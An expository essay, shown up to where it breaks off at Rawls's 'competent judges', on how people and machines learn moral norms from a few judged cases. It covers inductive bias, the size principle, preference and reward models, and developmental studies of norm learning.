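# Learning moral norms from a few judged cases

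## What it means to learn a moral norm from a few judged cases

Learning a moral norm from judged cases means using a handful of situations, each with a verdict, to arrive at a rule that gives good verdicts on situations nobody has judged yet. Children do this when they stop snatching toys in general after a parent scolds them for snatching one. Judges do something similar when they settle a dispute by looking at earlier ones. Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build ethical decision-making into computers, have worked on the same task since the early 2000s. Developers of language models face it too, because they cannot write down in advance a verdict for everything a user might ask.

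A norm is a rule that determines which actions are required, permitted or forbidden, and under what conditions. A labelled case is a description of a situation together with a judgment of which action is right, wrong or better. Features are the only properties of a case that the learner may use, such as harm, consent or a broken promise. Background knowledge is what the learner has before it sees any cases, and it covers the features, other concepts, rules already known and limits on the form a new rule may take. It determines the hypothesis space, which is the set of norms the learner can consider. Generalization is correct judgment on cases that were not used in learning.

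### Four labels and sixteen rules

Suppose a learner describes every case by three yes/no features: whether the action did harm, whether the person affected consented, and whether the agent meant the effect. That makes eight kinds of case. A rule labels each kind "wrong" or "fine", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A teacher labels four of the eight kinds.

| Harm | Consent | Intention | Example | Label |
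|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | A man punches a stranger | wrong |
| yes | no | no | A driver reading his phone hits a pedestrian | wrong |
| yes | yes | yes | A surgeon cuts open a patient who agreed to it | fine |
| no | no | yes | A neighbour waters the plants next door without asking | fine |
| yes | yes | no | The surgeon's hand slips and severs a nerve | none |
| no | yes | yes | A friend borrows a bicycle with leave and returns it | none |
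| no | yes | no | A guest, told to help herself, takes her host's own mug unawares | none |
| no | no | no | A commuter brushes a stranger's sleeve | none |

With four entries open, 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 rules agree with the teacher's labels. On each unlabelled kind of case, eight of the 16 forbid the action and eight permit it, so the learner can predict the label for the slipping scalpel no better than it could before the lesson. A fifth label would leave eight rules, which would split four against four on every kind still open. The remaining rules continue to split evenly after each new label, until the teacher has labelled all eight kinds and there is nothing left to predict.

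Suppose the learner considers only conjunctions, rules that forbid an action when it meets every condition on a list. The list can require a feature to be present, require it to be absent, or leave it out, so the three features give 3³ = 27 rules, including the empty list, which forbids everything. The punch and the careless driving differ only in intention, and both are wrong, so intention is not on the list. The surgeon's cut and the watered plants are both fine. The cut differs from the punch only in consent and the watering only in harm, so the list must include both "no consent" and "harm". The only rule left is that harm without consent is wrong, so the learner can now judge all eight kinds from four labels.

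Which norms the learner could rule out depended partly on the cases the teacher chose. If the teacher had used the returned bicycle instead of the surgeon, "harm is wrong" would also have fit the judgments.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one norm to another when both fit the cases it has seen. In a standard definition from 1980, which Gordon and desJardins quote, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used the word "bias" for every basis on which a learner picks between rival generalizations, apart from whether they fit the examples. Bias in this sense is not a fault. A learner that treats all 256 rules alike has no such basis, which leads to the sixteen-rule deadlock.

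How much a smaller hypothesis space saves can be put in figures. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves a standard bound for a learner that returns a rule fitting all N of its cases. If the cases are independent random draws and the true norm is one of the K rules in the hypothesis space, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate on further draws from the same source is at most

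$$\frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

With ten yes/no features instead of three, there are 1,024 kinds of case, 59,049 conjunctions, and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. According to the bound, 140 random cases are enough to be 95 percent sure of an error rate of at most 10 percent if the learner considers only conjunctions. If it considers every possible rule, the number rises to 7,128, nearly seven times the number of kinds of case. A lucky or well-taught learner can manage with fewer. For four random cases and 27 rules, the bound is above 100 percent and so gives no guarantee; the learner in the example succeeded because its teacher picked the cases.

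### When the true norm lies outside the hypothesis space

All this saving depends on the true norm being a conjunction. Suppose instead that harm is wrong unless the person consented to it and the agent intended it. A patient who consents to an operation, for example, accepts the surgeon's deliberate cut but not an accidental slip. This norm fits all four labels, but no conjunction can express it. A learner restricted to conjunctions therefore wrongly permits the slip. Only one conjunction fits the labels, so the learner is as sure of this verdict as of the others.

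If the teacher now labels the slip "wrong", none of the 27 rules fits and the learner has no norm. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, in *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, says this can easily happen and that a single mislabelled example can also cause it. This is a serious weakness for moral cases, because the people who label them make mistakes and disagree.

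The same textbook contrasts a restriction bias, which removes rules from consideration, with a preference bias, which keeps them all and ranks them. A learner that preferred short rules but kept all 256 would also start from "harm without consent". After learning about the slip, it would move to a longer rule, but two rules would tie for shortest. One is the true rule, and the other is a stranger rule that forbids harm without consent and also everything unintended, even the brushed sleeve. A learner with a preference bias can therefore recover from a wrong first guess, but it needs more cases to do so.

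A bias can also be worse than none. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that at least one of the generalizations that fit the data gets every new case wrong. If "harm without consent" is the true norm, one of the sixteen surviving rules forbids all four unlabelled actions and is wrong about each of them. A learner biased towards that rule would do worse than one that tossed a coin.

David Hume raised this problem in 1739 when he asked what justifies inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. In Henderson's reconstruction of his argument, in *The Problem of Induction*, pure reasoning cannot justify them, because there is no contradiction in the course of nature changing. Experience cannot justify them either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the unobserved resembles the observed. Hume attributed such inferences to custom. In his "new riddle" of 1955,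 Nelson Goodman accepted that people have this habit and asked which regularities they should project, or extend to new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives his example: an object is "grue" if someone examines it before a future time t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two hypotheses disagree about emeralds first examined after t. Similarly, a moral rule could say that harm without consent is wrong until 2040 and harm with consent is wrong from then on, and it would fit every verdict anyone has given so far. Banning predicates that mention a date does not help, because in a language whose basic words were "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", the definition of "green" would need a date. Goodman's answer was that people project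 the predicates they have successfully used before, which he called entrenched. Whoever picks the features for a moral learner chooses which predicates it will project, before it receives any labels.

Methods for learning norms differ mainly in where they put the bias. Inductive logic programming (ILP) searches for logical rules that, together with background knowledge, cover the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, attribute ILP's ability to learn from few examples to this background knowledge, which can include rules, constraints and general principles as well as features. Bayesian learners assign degrees of belief to possible rules. When the examples are drawn from a rule's own instances, these learners follow the size principle, so each example increases support for narrower rules that fit over broader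 ones. They can also learn overhypotheses, which are expectations about what kind of rule the next one will be. Casuistry settles a new case by comparing it with settled ones, without using a general rule. A settled case that guides or constrains later decisions in this way is called a precedent. The bias in casuistry lies in what counts as a relevant similarity.

### Judgments in the form of preferences

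Much of the data for present-day systems consists of choices between two options, without any verdict of "wrong" or "fine". Preference learning fits a model to such choices, usually to obtain a score or a policy. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zhao writes for a situation x and two options a and b as

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}.$$

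Here r is an unobserved score. If the two options have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If option a scores 1 point higher, its chance is about 73 percent, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88 percent. Training adjusts r to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. A model trained this way to score responses or actions is called a reward model.

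The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every option in a situation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. This matters because a norm needs a line between permitted and forbidden, and comparisons alone do not determine where that line is. If raters agree that lying to a friend is better than robbing him, the model will learn to rank the two, but not whether the lie is permitted. Comparisons also do not fully determine the reasons behind a choice. In Zhao's example, a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat, but the choice does not show how much the rater values caution or brevity.

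Developers often train reward models end-to-end, from input text to score, with no stated features or rules in between. These models still have an inductive bias, but it is harder to inspect. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an example. Modern networks typically use piecewise linear units, which extrapolate in a straight line far from the training data. The estimated reward therefore tends towards plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs, though no one chose this as the right way to judge them. Some developers put explicit guidance back in with a constitution, a list of written principles used to judge responses or actions.

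### Four meanings of "generalizes better"

A method that builds in background knowledge can generalize better by one measure, and worse by another, than a system trained directly on labels or preferences.

It can mean needing fewer cases. The learner restricted to conjunctions settled all eight kinds after four labels, and the unrestricted one needed eight.

Learning a moral norm from a few judged cases can mean becoming more accurate on new cases much like the old ones, such as another punch or another careless driver. This is trivial when the three features are already given, because the new case is identical to a labelled one. It becomes hard when the learner has to identify the features from a page of prose, and a system trained on a great deal of text may well have the advantage there.

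It can also mean accuracy on new combinations of known features. The slipping scalpel is an example, since the teacher had shown harm, consent and lack of intention, but never all together. Researchers call this compositional generalization, and *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that the field has no standard way of testing it. Across the more than 5,000 vision models trained for that study, an architecture built to favour such generalization clearly improved on standard ones with few extra parameters. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) collects similar results for systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. These systems generalized from short additions to longer ones, and from a few disks to more in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The built-in rules for those tasks hold at every size,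 but the survey notes that the benefit depends on whether the encoded knowledge is still valid in the new setting. Moral knowledge often stops being valid beyond a certain range of cases. For example, a rule that consent excuses harm works tolerably for adults but badly for small children.

Varied training data can also prepare a model for new combinations, as built-in structure or a stated rule would. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how reliably particular tokens, the units of text a model reads, filled particular roles in the training data, and then tested the models with the roles reversed. Models trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed the reversed test when the pairing in training had been perfect, while models trained on a larger vocabulary passed at every level of pairing. Similarly, a moral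 learner whose training cases always show strangers doing the harm may misjudge the first case in which a friend does it.

Finally, it can mean accuracy on situations with features the learner has never seen. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses strings of letters to show how this differs from new combinations. For a model trained on A P P L, the string P A L P rearranges familiar parts, while A P P Y contains a new one. In the moral example, suppose the friend with the bicycle breaks a promise to bring it back by noon, with no harm done. The three-feature learner has no feature for the promise. More labels will not help, because if a teacher calls the late return wrong and the punctual one fine, the learner gets opposite labels for cases it cannot tell apart, and none of the 256 rules fits. An end-to-end system has the words about the promise in its input, though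 it may still misjudge them.

### Predicting a judgment and judging correctly

So far "correct" has meant "in agreement with the teacher". Researchers can measure this agreement, but it differs from being morally right. A model that perfectly predicted the verdicts of American slaveholders in 1850 would score 100 percent on a test they had labelled, and it would label helping an enslaved person escape as wrong.

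Predictive accuracy cannot settle some disagreements about norms, even in principle. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) considers choices under risk, where one action has a 20 percent chance of an outcome worth −2 and an 80 percent chance of one worth 4. An agent who maximizes expected value counts this action as worth 2.8, while a cautious agent picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The paper observes that the two procedures take about the same computing time but that the choice between them makes a significant moral difference. Enough labelled cases could show which procedure most people follow, but more labels of the same sort would not decide which one people ought to follow.

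Labels also vary in quality as evidence. Zhao lists several influences on preference data, including ambiguity, fatigue, the wording of the instructions, expertise and real disagreement about values. Zhao also warns that a reward score is a modelling device, distinct from human values.

People who reason about ethics can revise their earlier judgments of cases, which most learning systems cannot do. Goodman held that people justify rules of inference by adjusting rules and particular judgments to each other until the two agree, and John Rawls later named this procedure reflective equilibrium. A person who finds that an otherwise convincing norm condemns a case she had called fine may decide that she was wrong about the case. A learner trained only to fit its labels cannot conclude that a label is wrong, so its accuracy measures how closely it matches its judges but not whether they judged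 well.

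## How people learn moral rules from few examples

A parent who tells a child not to draw on the wall seldom says whether the rule also applies to the child's cousin, or whether the child has to stop the cousin from drawing. Children reach a view on such questions anyway. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) say that any explanation of this ability has to work for one or a few examples, even when nobody points out the cases the rule doesn't cover. They cite an analysis of family conversations in which parents rarely gave explicit moral instruction and, when they did, mostly said "no!" or "don't!".

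The three-feature learner in the previous section had an easier task because its teacher labelled two cases "fine" as well as two "wrong". If it had seen only the two wrong cases, the punch and the careless driver, four of the 27 conjunctions would still fit, including the one that forbids everything. The learner would need something other than fit to choose among them.

### The size principle

The size principle favours the narrowest rule that covers the examples. Suppose a parent scolds a child for pouring paint on the carpet, for flicking a paintbrush over it, and for walking across it with paint on her soles. Two rules fit all three scoldings. An act-based rule forbids putting paint on the carpet, and in this simplified example it covers only those three kinds of case. A consequence-based rule forbids paint getting onto the carpet in any way the child could have prevented. It covers six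 kinds, because it also forbids watching her brother pour the paint, ignoring a pot that is about to tip, and letting the dog in with paint on its paws.

If the scoldings are independent random draws from the rule's violations, and every kind of violation is equally likely, then each example had a 1 in 3 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 6 chance under the broad one. For all three examples together, the ratio is

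$$\frac{(1/3)^3}{(1/6)^3} = \frac{216}{27} = 8.$$

The evidence therefore favours the act-based rule by 8 to 1. In general, a rule that covers s kinds of case gives any particular sequence of n examples a probability of (1/s)ⁿ, provided it covers them all. By Bayes' theorem, the learner multiplies the 8 to 1 ratio by her prior odds for the two rules. If she began with even odds, she should now be 89 percent sure of the act-based rule. If she began at 10 to 1 for the broad rule, she should still favour it by 10 to 8, but a fourth scolding for an act would shift the odds to 16 to 10 for the act-based rule.

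In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, the philosopher Joshua May (2023) explains the idea with dice. A friend picks one die at random from a set with between six and ten sides, rolls it 12 times, and gets a number below 6 every time. A ten-sided die could produce those rolls, but under the formula the six-sided die is about 459 times as likely.

This holds only if the examples are drawn from the rule's violations. Suppose the child picks three things she has done and asks her parent about each. Under both rules, the answer is "wrong" every time, so the answers don't change her odds. The odds also depend on how often each kind of violation occurs. Children spill paint more often than they stand by while others spill it. If 90 percent of scoldings under the broad rule would concern acts, each of the three acts has a 30 percent chance of being the next example, and three examples favour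 the narrow rule by only about 1.4 to 1.

Anyone who designs a learning machine around this principle has to record how people chose the cases, as well as how they judged them. When a lawyer picks four violations to illustrate a rule, the cases she left out are also evidence about the rule. But if a company sends a rater four incidents chosen at random, the machine needs some incidents labeled "fine" before it can narrow down the rule.

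### Acts, omissions and expectations about rules

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) used the size principle to explain why people interpret moral rules more narrowly than a utilitarian would. A utilitarian who cares about broken promises wants fewer of them, whoever breaks them. Most people think the rule forbids them to break their own promises but does not oblige them to stop others from breaking theirs. Some psychologists attribute such distinctions to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar. Nichols and colleagues argued that a learner with limited and ambiguous evidence could learn these distinctions by ordinary statistical reasoning, because a person's own breaches are a subset of all breaches.

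In the experiments described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants first saw violations in which somebody did something that caused an outcome, and then judged new cases. They extended the rule to other acts that caused other outcomes, but did not count it as a violation when somebody failed to prevent the outcome. They learned to apply the rule to omissions only when the training examples included omissions.

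Participants inferred an act-based rule from a single violation, which the size principle has trouble explaining on its own. In the carpet example, one scolding favours the act-based rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, proposed that people also bring an overhypothesis, here the expectation that a new rule will be act-based because most of the rules they have learned were.

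A small calculation shows how the two would work together. A learner who has met five rules, four act-based and one consequence-based, might use those proportions to predict the sixth. She starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of an act-based rule, and a single scolding for an act raises them to 8 to 1. If she then learns one more consequence-based rule, the share of such rules in her experience rises from one fifth to one third. If she learns three more instead of one, it rises to one half, and she starts on the next rule with no preference for either type.

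Ayars and Nichols tested for this kind of shift in three studies. In the first, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, and then learned a new rule from examples. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule forbade allowing the outcome. In the second, participants who had learned three consequence-based rules expected the next rule to be consequence-based more often than those who had learned only one. In the third, participants read examples of either laws about acts or strict-liability laws, which a person breaks even by causing harm accidentally. Those who read the strict-liability examples were more likely to think that a new rule also covered accidents.

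These results count against a fixed bias. They do not show that people acquired the bias from experience, because an inborn expectation could also change after three contrary rules. Evidence that the bias is acquired has to come from what children hear. May reports that recorded conversations suggest adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or should not do, which is the kind of input the theory requires.

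A machine that has learned several norms can learn the next one from fewer examples, but it will also apply the form of the old norms to the new one, even when it doesn't fit. For example, if it has learned factory safety rules that all forbid even accidental violations, it might conclude from one rebuke for rudeness that people are forbidden to offend others even by mistake.

### Whom a rule binds

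Rules also differ in whom they apply to. Partington and colleagues call a norm parochial if it binds only some groups, and inclusive if it binds everyone. Many psychologists have explained parochial norms by a tribal bias, an automatic tendency to treat whatever a group does as binding on that group alone. The size principle offers another explanation. If a rule bound everyone, it would be a strange coincidence for all the violations a learner sees to come from a small minority, so the learner can infer that the rule binds only that minority.

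Partington and colleagues showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. In three of the four conditions, the inhabitants belonged to two invented peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 percent of each people wore a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from one people, and labelled each "against the rule". Participants judged whether other ribbon-wearers were breaking the rule too. The experimenters varied only the share of inhabitants who belonged to the rule-breakers' people.

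| Rule-breakers' people as share of the island | Judgments extending the rule to the other people | Prediction, four independent examples | Prediction, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | under 1% | 17% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% | 33% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% | 44% |

The middle column of predictions assumes a learner who starts with even odds between a parochial and an inclusive rule. Adults moved in the predicted direction, but far less than the formula predicts. A tribal bias cannot explain the movement, because the two peoples dressed alike in every condition. Partington and colleagues attribute the gap between prediction and response to a prior leaning towards inclusive rules, but no single prior explains it in every row. A learner would need starting odds of about 240 to 1 for the inclusive rule to reach the 28 percent in the first row, but only about 2 to 1 to match the last. The predictions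 in the right-hand column, which apply the same formula to one example instead of four, are much closer to the adults' responses. Participants may not have seen the four Glerks as independent draws, since a video picked them out one after another. The averages don't show whether this was the reason, because they combine people who may have reasoned quite differently.

Learners need some prior preference for broader rules in any case, because the size principle favours narrow ones. Partington and colleagues point out that if every logically possible rule starts with the same probability, the size principle always selects the rule that covers exactly the cases already seen. That rule would forbid ribbons to those four Glerks and nobody else.

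That second pull seems strong early in life. In a version with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds gave a fully parochial pattern of answers in 33 percent of usable trials when the rule-breakers were a 20 percent minority, and in 18 percent when they were an 80 percent majority. Five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everybody about 60 percent of the time in both conditions. When the experimenter asked children to put the rule into words, their answers did vary with group size, more so among the older children.

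People also use agreement to judge how widely a norm applies. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols found that participants treated consensus about a moral claim as evidence that it holds universally. May compares this to a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month and then notices people in films calling it summer. The simplest explanation is that July is a winter month only in some places.

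### Norms from a single action

Three-year-olds will infer a norm without seeing any violation. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) showed children an action by an adult who gave no sign, in words or behaviour, that it was the proper thing to do. As *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (2024) describes the study, one person did something arbitrary with an unfamiliar object, and the children protested when another person did something different with it.

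Earlier work had removed the most obvious cues. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, experimenters left out phrases such as "this is the way it goes" and varied whether the adult seemed to be teaching. *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* found that three-year-olds objected ("No, not like that") in both cases, but kept objecting to repeat offenders for longer when the adult had been teaching.

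In *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) explain why developmental psychologists rely on protest to study whether children understand norms. A toddler who moves a pawn one square forward may be following the rule or may just happen to comply with it. Where an infant looks can reveal what she expects people to do, but not what she thinks they ought to do. A child who has nothing to gain but still corrects a stranger shows that she thinks the stranger did something wrong. Silence is harder to interpret, since the child may be shy. From studies of this kind, Schmidt and Rakoczy conclude that children have a robust grasp of norms by the age of two or three.

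A single action is equally consistent with a personal whim and a general rule. The children assumed it was a rule without any evidence for that reading. This assumption let them learn from one case, but it also means they will mistake a stranger's whim for a rule. In these experiments, the children generalized only from one person to another, with the same object on the same table. This does not show that a child would recognize the wrong in snatching a toy when it occurs in a different form, such as a friend reading her diary.

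Local evidence seems to correct some of the excess later. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026), differences between societies in how generously children behave begin to grow at around seven to ten years of age. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) report in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* that children also pick up such norms from brief exposure to a new setting and change their behavior to match.

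### Telling a norm from a taste

Adults who watch strangers face the same ambiguity, and they resolve it more carefully. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, describe a visitor in a foreign cafeteria who sees a diner carry her tray across the room. She may like tidying up, or there may be a norm of returning trays. A second diner walks off without his tray, which makes the norm less likely. Then somebody tells him off, and the norm becomes likely again. Tan and Ong propose that people treat desires as individual and norms as constraints that everyone in the setting shares. The visitor can therefore use several people's behaviour to infer one norm, but can learn little from it about what the next stranger wants.

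Their model contains a possible norm, an actor and a judge. The norm can influence what the actor and the judge each want and do. To test the model, they gave 200 Americans two stories, one about returning trays and one about littering. Some participants estimated the model's inputs, such as how likely a person is to return a tray if she does not want to but a norm exists. Others judged what followed from the events, such as how likely the norm is after somebody has left a tray and a bystander has said nothing. The model's conclusions, computed from the first group's answers, correlated with the second group's judgments at 0.94 for trays and 0.93 for litter.

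A model with desires and no norm also reached 0.94 for the trays, which weakens the evidence from those high figures. Only the littering story distinguished the two models, with the desires-only model reaching 0.77. Tan and Ong suggest that a prohibition's influence is easier to see because prohibitions tend to go against what people want. The practical advice for anyone training a machine on observed behaviour is to include cases in which people acted against their own convenience or somebody objected.

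### Learning from corrections and from consequences

Two studies from 2025 gave adults a longer series of cases. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save from kidnappers. Each group appeared as silhouettes inside the spots of a die, and in the first experiment both dice always held the same number of people. For some of the 130 participants, the "correct" choice was the die with fewer spots, for others it was the die with more, and a control group received no feedback. Those who received feedback got it on their first 30 choices but not on the next 20.

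Participants learned these rules very fast. Those with the fewer-spots rule chose correctly 94 percent of the time during training and 97 percent afterwards. They made about two mistakes in 30 training trials, which is close to the best possible for someone who starts by guessing. But the rule used one visible feature, the test repeated the same dilemma, and only the word "correct" made the rule a moral one.

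The second experiment, with 240 new participants, is more informative. The training was the same, but in the test one die now held more people than the other. Participants trained to pick the die with more spots now saw the larger group on the die with fewer spots. They chose the larger group in 66 percent of trials, compared with 89 percent in the control group. The learned rule still influenced some participants, and the wide spread of scores suggests that some stuck to it while others dropped it. Participants dropped it because they already believed that more lives matter more, not because any label had contradicted it. A system with only the 30 labels would have had no reason to drop the rule.

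Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave participants outcomes instead of corrections. Across four experiments, 2,328 people worked through 13 realistic dilemmas. Each dilemma had one option favoured by a moral rule and one favoured by cost–benefit reasoning, and participants saw the outcome of their choice before moving on. For half of them, the cost–benefit option always turned out well, and for the other half, the rule-based option did. In the first experiment, choices of the cost–benefit option rose from 52 to 68 percent in the first group and fell from 56 to 44 percent in the second.

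In the fourth experiment, some of this learning carried over to what looked like an unrelated study by different researchers, which participants took an average of two hours later. Among those who had learned about the strategies themselves, moral convictions and the way they split real donations depended on which strategy had succeeded. Not everyone learned about the strategies, though. Maier and colleagues compared computational models of each participant's choices in the second experiment. Where cost–benefit reasoning succeeded, 89 percent of participants seemed to learn which strategy to trust. Where rules succeeded, only 28 percent did, and 67 percent seemed to learn something about whether to act or hold back, which the experimenters had varied separately from the strategy. Participants generalized differently even though they faced the same kind of dilemmas and received equally consistent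 feedback.

Learning norms from outcomes is also risky. In this experiment, the researchers decided which strategy would work. In everyday life, people can get good feedback on a bad decision, as when someone drives home drunk without hitting anyone.

### The case for an innate moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail doubts that any of this explains how children acquire moral knowledge. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* (Demont, 2013) describes his project as an account of moral and legal intuitions modeled on Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Chomsky argued that children master a grammar far richer than the sentences they hear could teach them, so they must be born with much of it. Mikhail makes the same "poverty of the stimulus" argument about morality. In his model, a person who hears of a case first converts it into a structured description of acts, circumstances and intentions, which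 separates means from side effects. She then applies rules, such as a prohibition of battery or a duty to rescue, that she was never taught and usually cannot state.

Nichols (2021), in *Rational rules*, offers statistical learning as the alternative explanation of how people learn act-based rules, why they expect new rules to be act-based, and why they assume that whatever no rule forbids is allowed. May explains this last assumption as an inference about teaching. If a helpful adult lists what is forbidden, the learner can conclude that the rest is permitted.

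Mikhail has three objections. First, the theory takes for granted much of what needs explaining, including the concepts of agent, intention, cause and wrong, the hypothesis space and the statistical methods. Second, Nichols shows only how children might learn rules from their evidence, but nativists claimed that such learning was improbable given what happens in actual childhoods, not that it was impossible. His third and most specific objection is that the rules in the experiments are too crude. Ordinary moral knowledge includes self-defence, duress, provocation, mistake of fact, negligence and the principle of double effect, some of which require comparing what somebody did with what he could have done instead.

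Nichols offers an explanation of how people learn double effect, the principle that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause it on purpose. In May's example, one pupil makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, and another sets off the fire alarm knowing that a classmate will cry. Harms that people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so if adults scold children only for intended harms, the size principle favours the narrower rule, which forbids only those. This explains one part of double effect, which usually also requires that the good outweigh the harm and that no less harmful means be available. A learner could not derive those conditions by choosing between a smaller and a larger set of forbidden outcomes, because they compare an act with its alternatives.

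Negligence rules are harder still to learn. May notes that a learner who sees adults condemn unintended harms should infer a broader rule, and the strict-liability study by Ayars and Nichols shows that people can make that inference. But strict liability applies to everyone who causes the harm, while negligence applies only to those who took too little care. Learning a negligence rule therefore requires some idea of reasonable care, and no study of this kind has shown that people can get that idea from a few examples. May adds that such rules are common in everyday life, since people mostly wrong each other through unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays.

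The best reply about concepts is that a child needs "agent", "intention" and "cause" to understand why somebody opened the fridge, so they need not belong to a moral faculty. "Wrong" is harder to explain this way. The early appearance of moral behaviour does not settle whether such a faculty exists. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) observes that five-year-olds favour relatives and return help, and that researchers do not think either habit requires mental machinery specific to norms. The evidence supports Nichols's claim that learners who already have the concepts to state a rule can use general-purpose inference to work out its scope, but it does not give comparable support to his account of where the complex rules come from.

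Both sides of the dispute over whether moral distinctions are innate or acquired in childhood assume that a learner can tell intended harms from foreseen ones before the first scolding. An engineer can use this shared assumption without settling the dispute. A machine that lacks the distinction will not learn it from the size principle.

### What a rule is for

*Learning social rules* accepts that the experiments show a sensible way of learning arbitrary rules, or even laws, but objects that moral rules should not be arbitrary. People can ask what purpose a rule serves, and change it if it serves that purpose badly. The post gives the example of a law that lets only men vote. Restricting the vote to men serves no plausible purpose, and neither would restricting it to people with odd-numbered birthdays. But a learner who follows the size principle and has seen only men vote will conclude that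 only men may vote, and each further example will make her more certain.

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues argue that the ideal way to settle a conflict of interests would be for everyone affected to negotiate. Because that takes too much time and effort, people use shortcuts. They follow rules, which on this account are the reused terms of earlier agreements, or they imagine how the bargaining would go, or they weigh up everyone's welfare. When circumstances change, they revise a rule much as they would renegotiate a contract.

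People may not agree to the division that maximizes their total welfare. In the paper's example, two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second produces the largest total, $20, but the first would never agree. A standard solution from bargaining theory, due to John Nash, maximizes the product of the two gains, which gives each person five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second.

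This view is attractive as an account of learning from few cases because it explains when a learner should stop trusting the examples. Suppose a newcomer has seen three people rebuked for stepping to the front of a canteen queue, and a fourth steps forward only to pick up a clean spoon. Every example supports a rebuke, but the newcomer can work out that nobody in the queue would mind, so she doesn't need a labelled case about spoons. However, she does need to know what the people in the queue want.

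Levine and colleagues present a theory, and the experiments they cite for the bargaining part mostly involve two people dividing resources. Bargaining also favours the strong, and they concede that some people have little or nothing to bargain with, and that many of us think those people still have basic rights. A machine that predicted agreements perfectly could still get those cases wrong.

### How few the cases really are

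Most of the adults in these experiments knew a lot about morality before they saw the first example. Tan and Ong found that many participants were certain of the norm about trays or litter before any character in the story had acted, and recommend more alien settings for future work. Even on the island of Hibbles and Glerks, which is about as alien as these settings get, participants already understood what a rule, a group, a violation and a visitor were. They only had to choose among a few rules that they could have put into words beforehand.

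Adults clearly learn something from a few cases. They can find a rule about dots within a couple of corrections, and three rules of an unfamiliar kind are enough to change what they expect of the next one. But no adult in these experiments formed a new moral concept from four examples, as a child at some point has to do with the concept of a promise. In the study by Maier and colleagues, thirteen dilemmas with perfectly consistent outcomes shifted choices by 11 to 16 percentage points, and those participants were only adjusting how much they trusted two methods they already had.

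Adults may make larger changes of mind through a different process. May discusses the rapid change in American attitudes towards gay people, which polls show across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations. He thinks many people came to love and respect a relative or friend who later came out, and then found they could not accept, for example, a daughter's relationship while condemning others just like it. They resolved the inconsistency by giving up the rule against such relationships. On this account, a single case was enough to change their minds when combined with their other beliefs, although nobody had told them whether it was right or wrong.

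A fair comparison between people and machines therefore has to account for what each knew before the first case. An adult who generalizes well from one violation has already encountered decades of moral judgments, and in that respect she is more like a pretrained language model than an untrained program. May suggests that artificial learners might help decide between Nichols and the nativists, since a failure to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them would count against Nichols. Language models do not provide that test, because they are trained on far more text than any child hears. A closer test would give a machine the concepts of agent, intention and cause, and then train it on about as many corrections, such as "no" and "don't", as a child hears.

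## Choosing, judging and describing the cases

Before a machine can learn moral norms from judged cases, the people building it have to choose the cases, find somebody to judge them, and decide which facts about each case to record. A learning method can seldom correct a bad choice later.

### Whose judgments count

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, proposed deriving moral principles from the verdicts of people who are likely to judge well. His "competent judges" need only normal intelligence, but they must know the facts of the case, reconsider their opinions when they hear new reasons, try to allow for their own prejudices, and be able to imagine what each conflicting interest means to the person who has it. Rawls kept moral principles out of this definition because, if competent judges were by definition people who accept a certain principle, their agreement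 would be no evidence for that principle.

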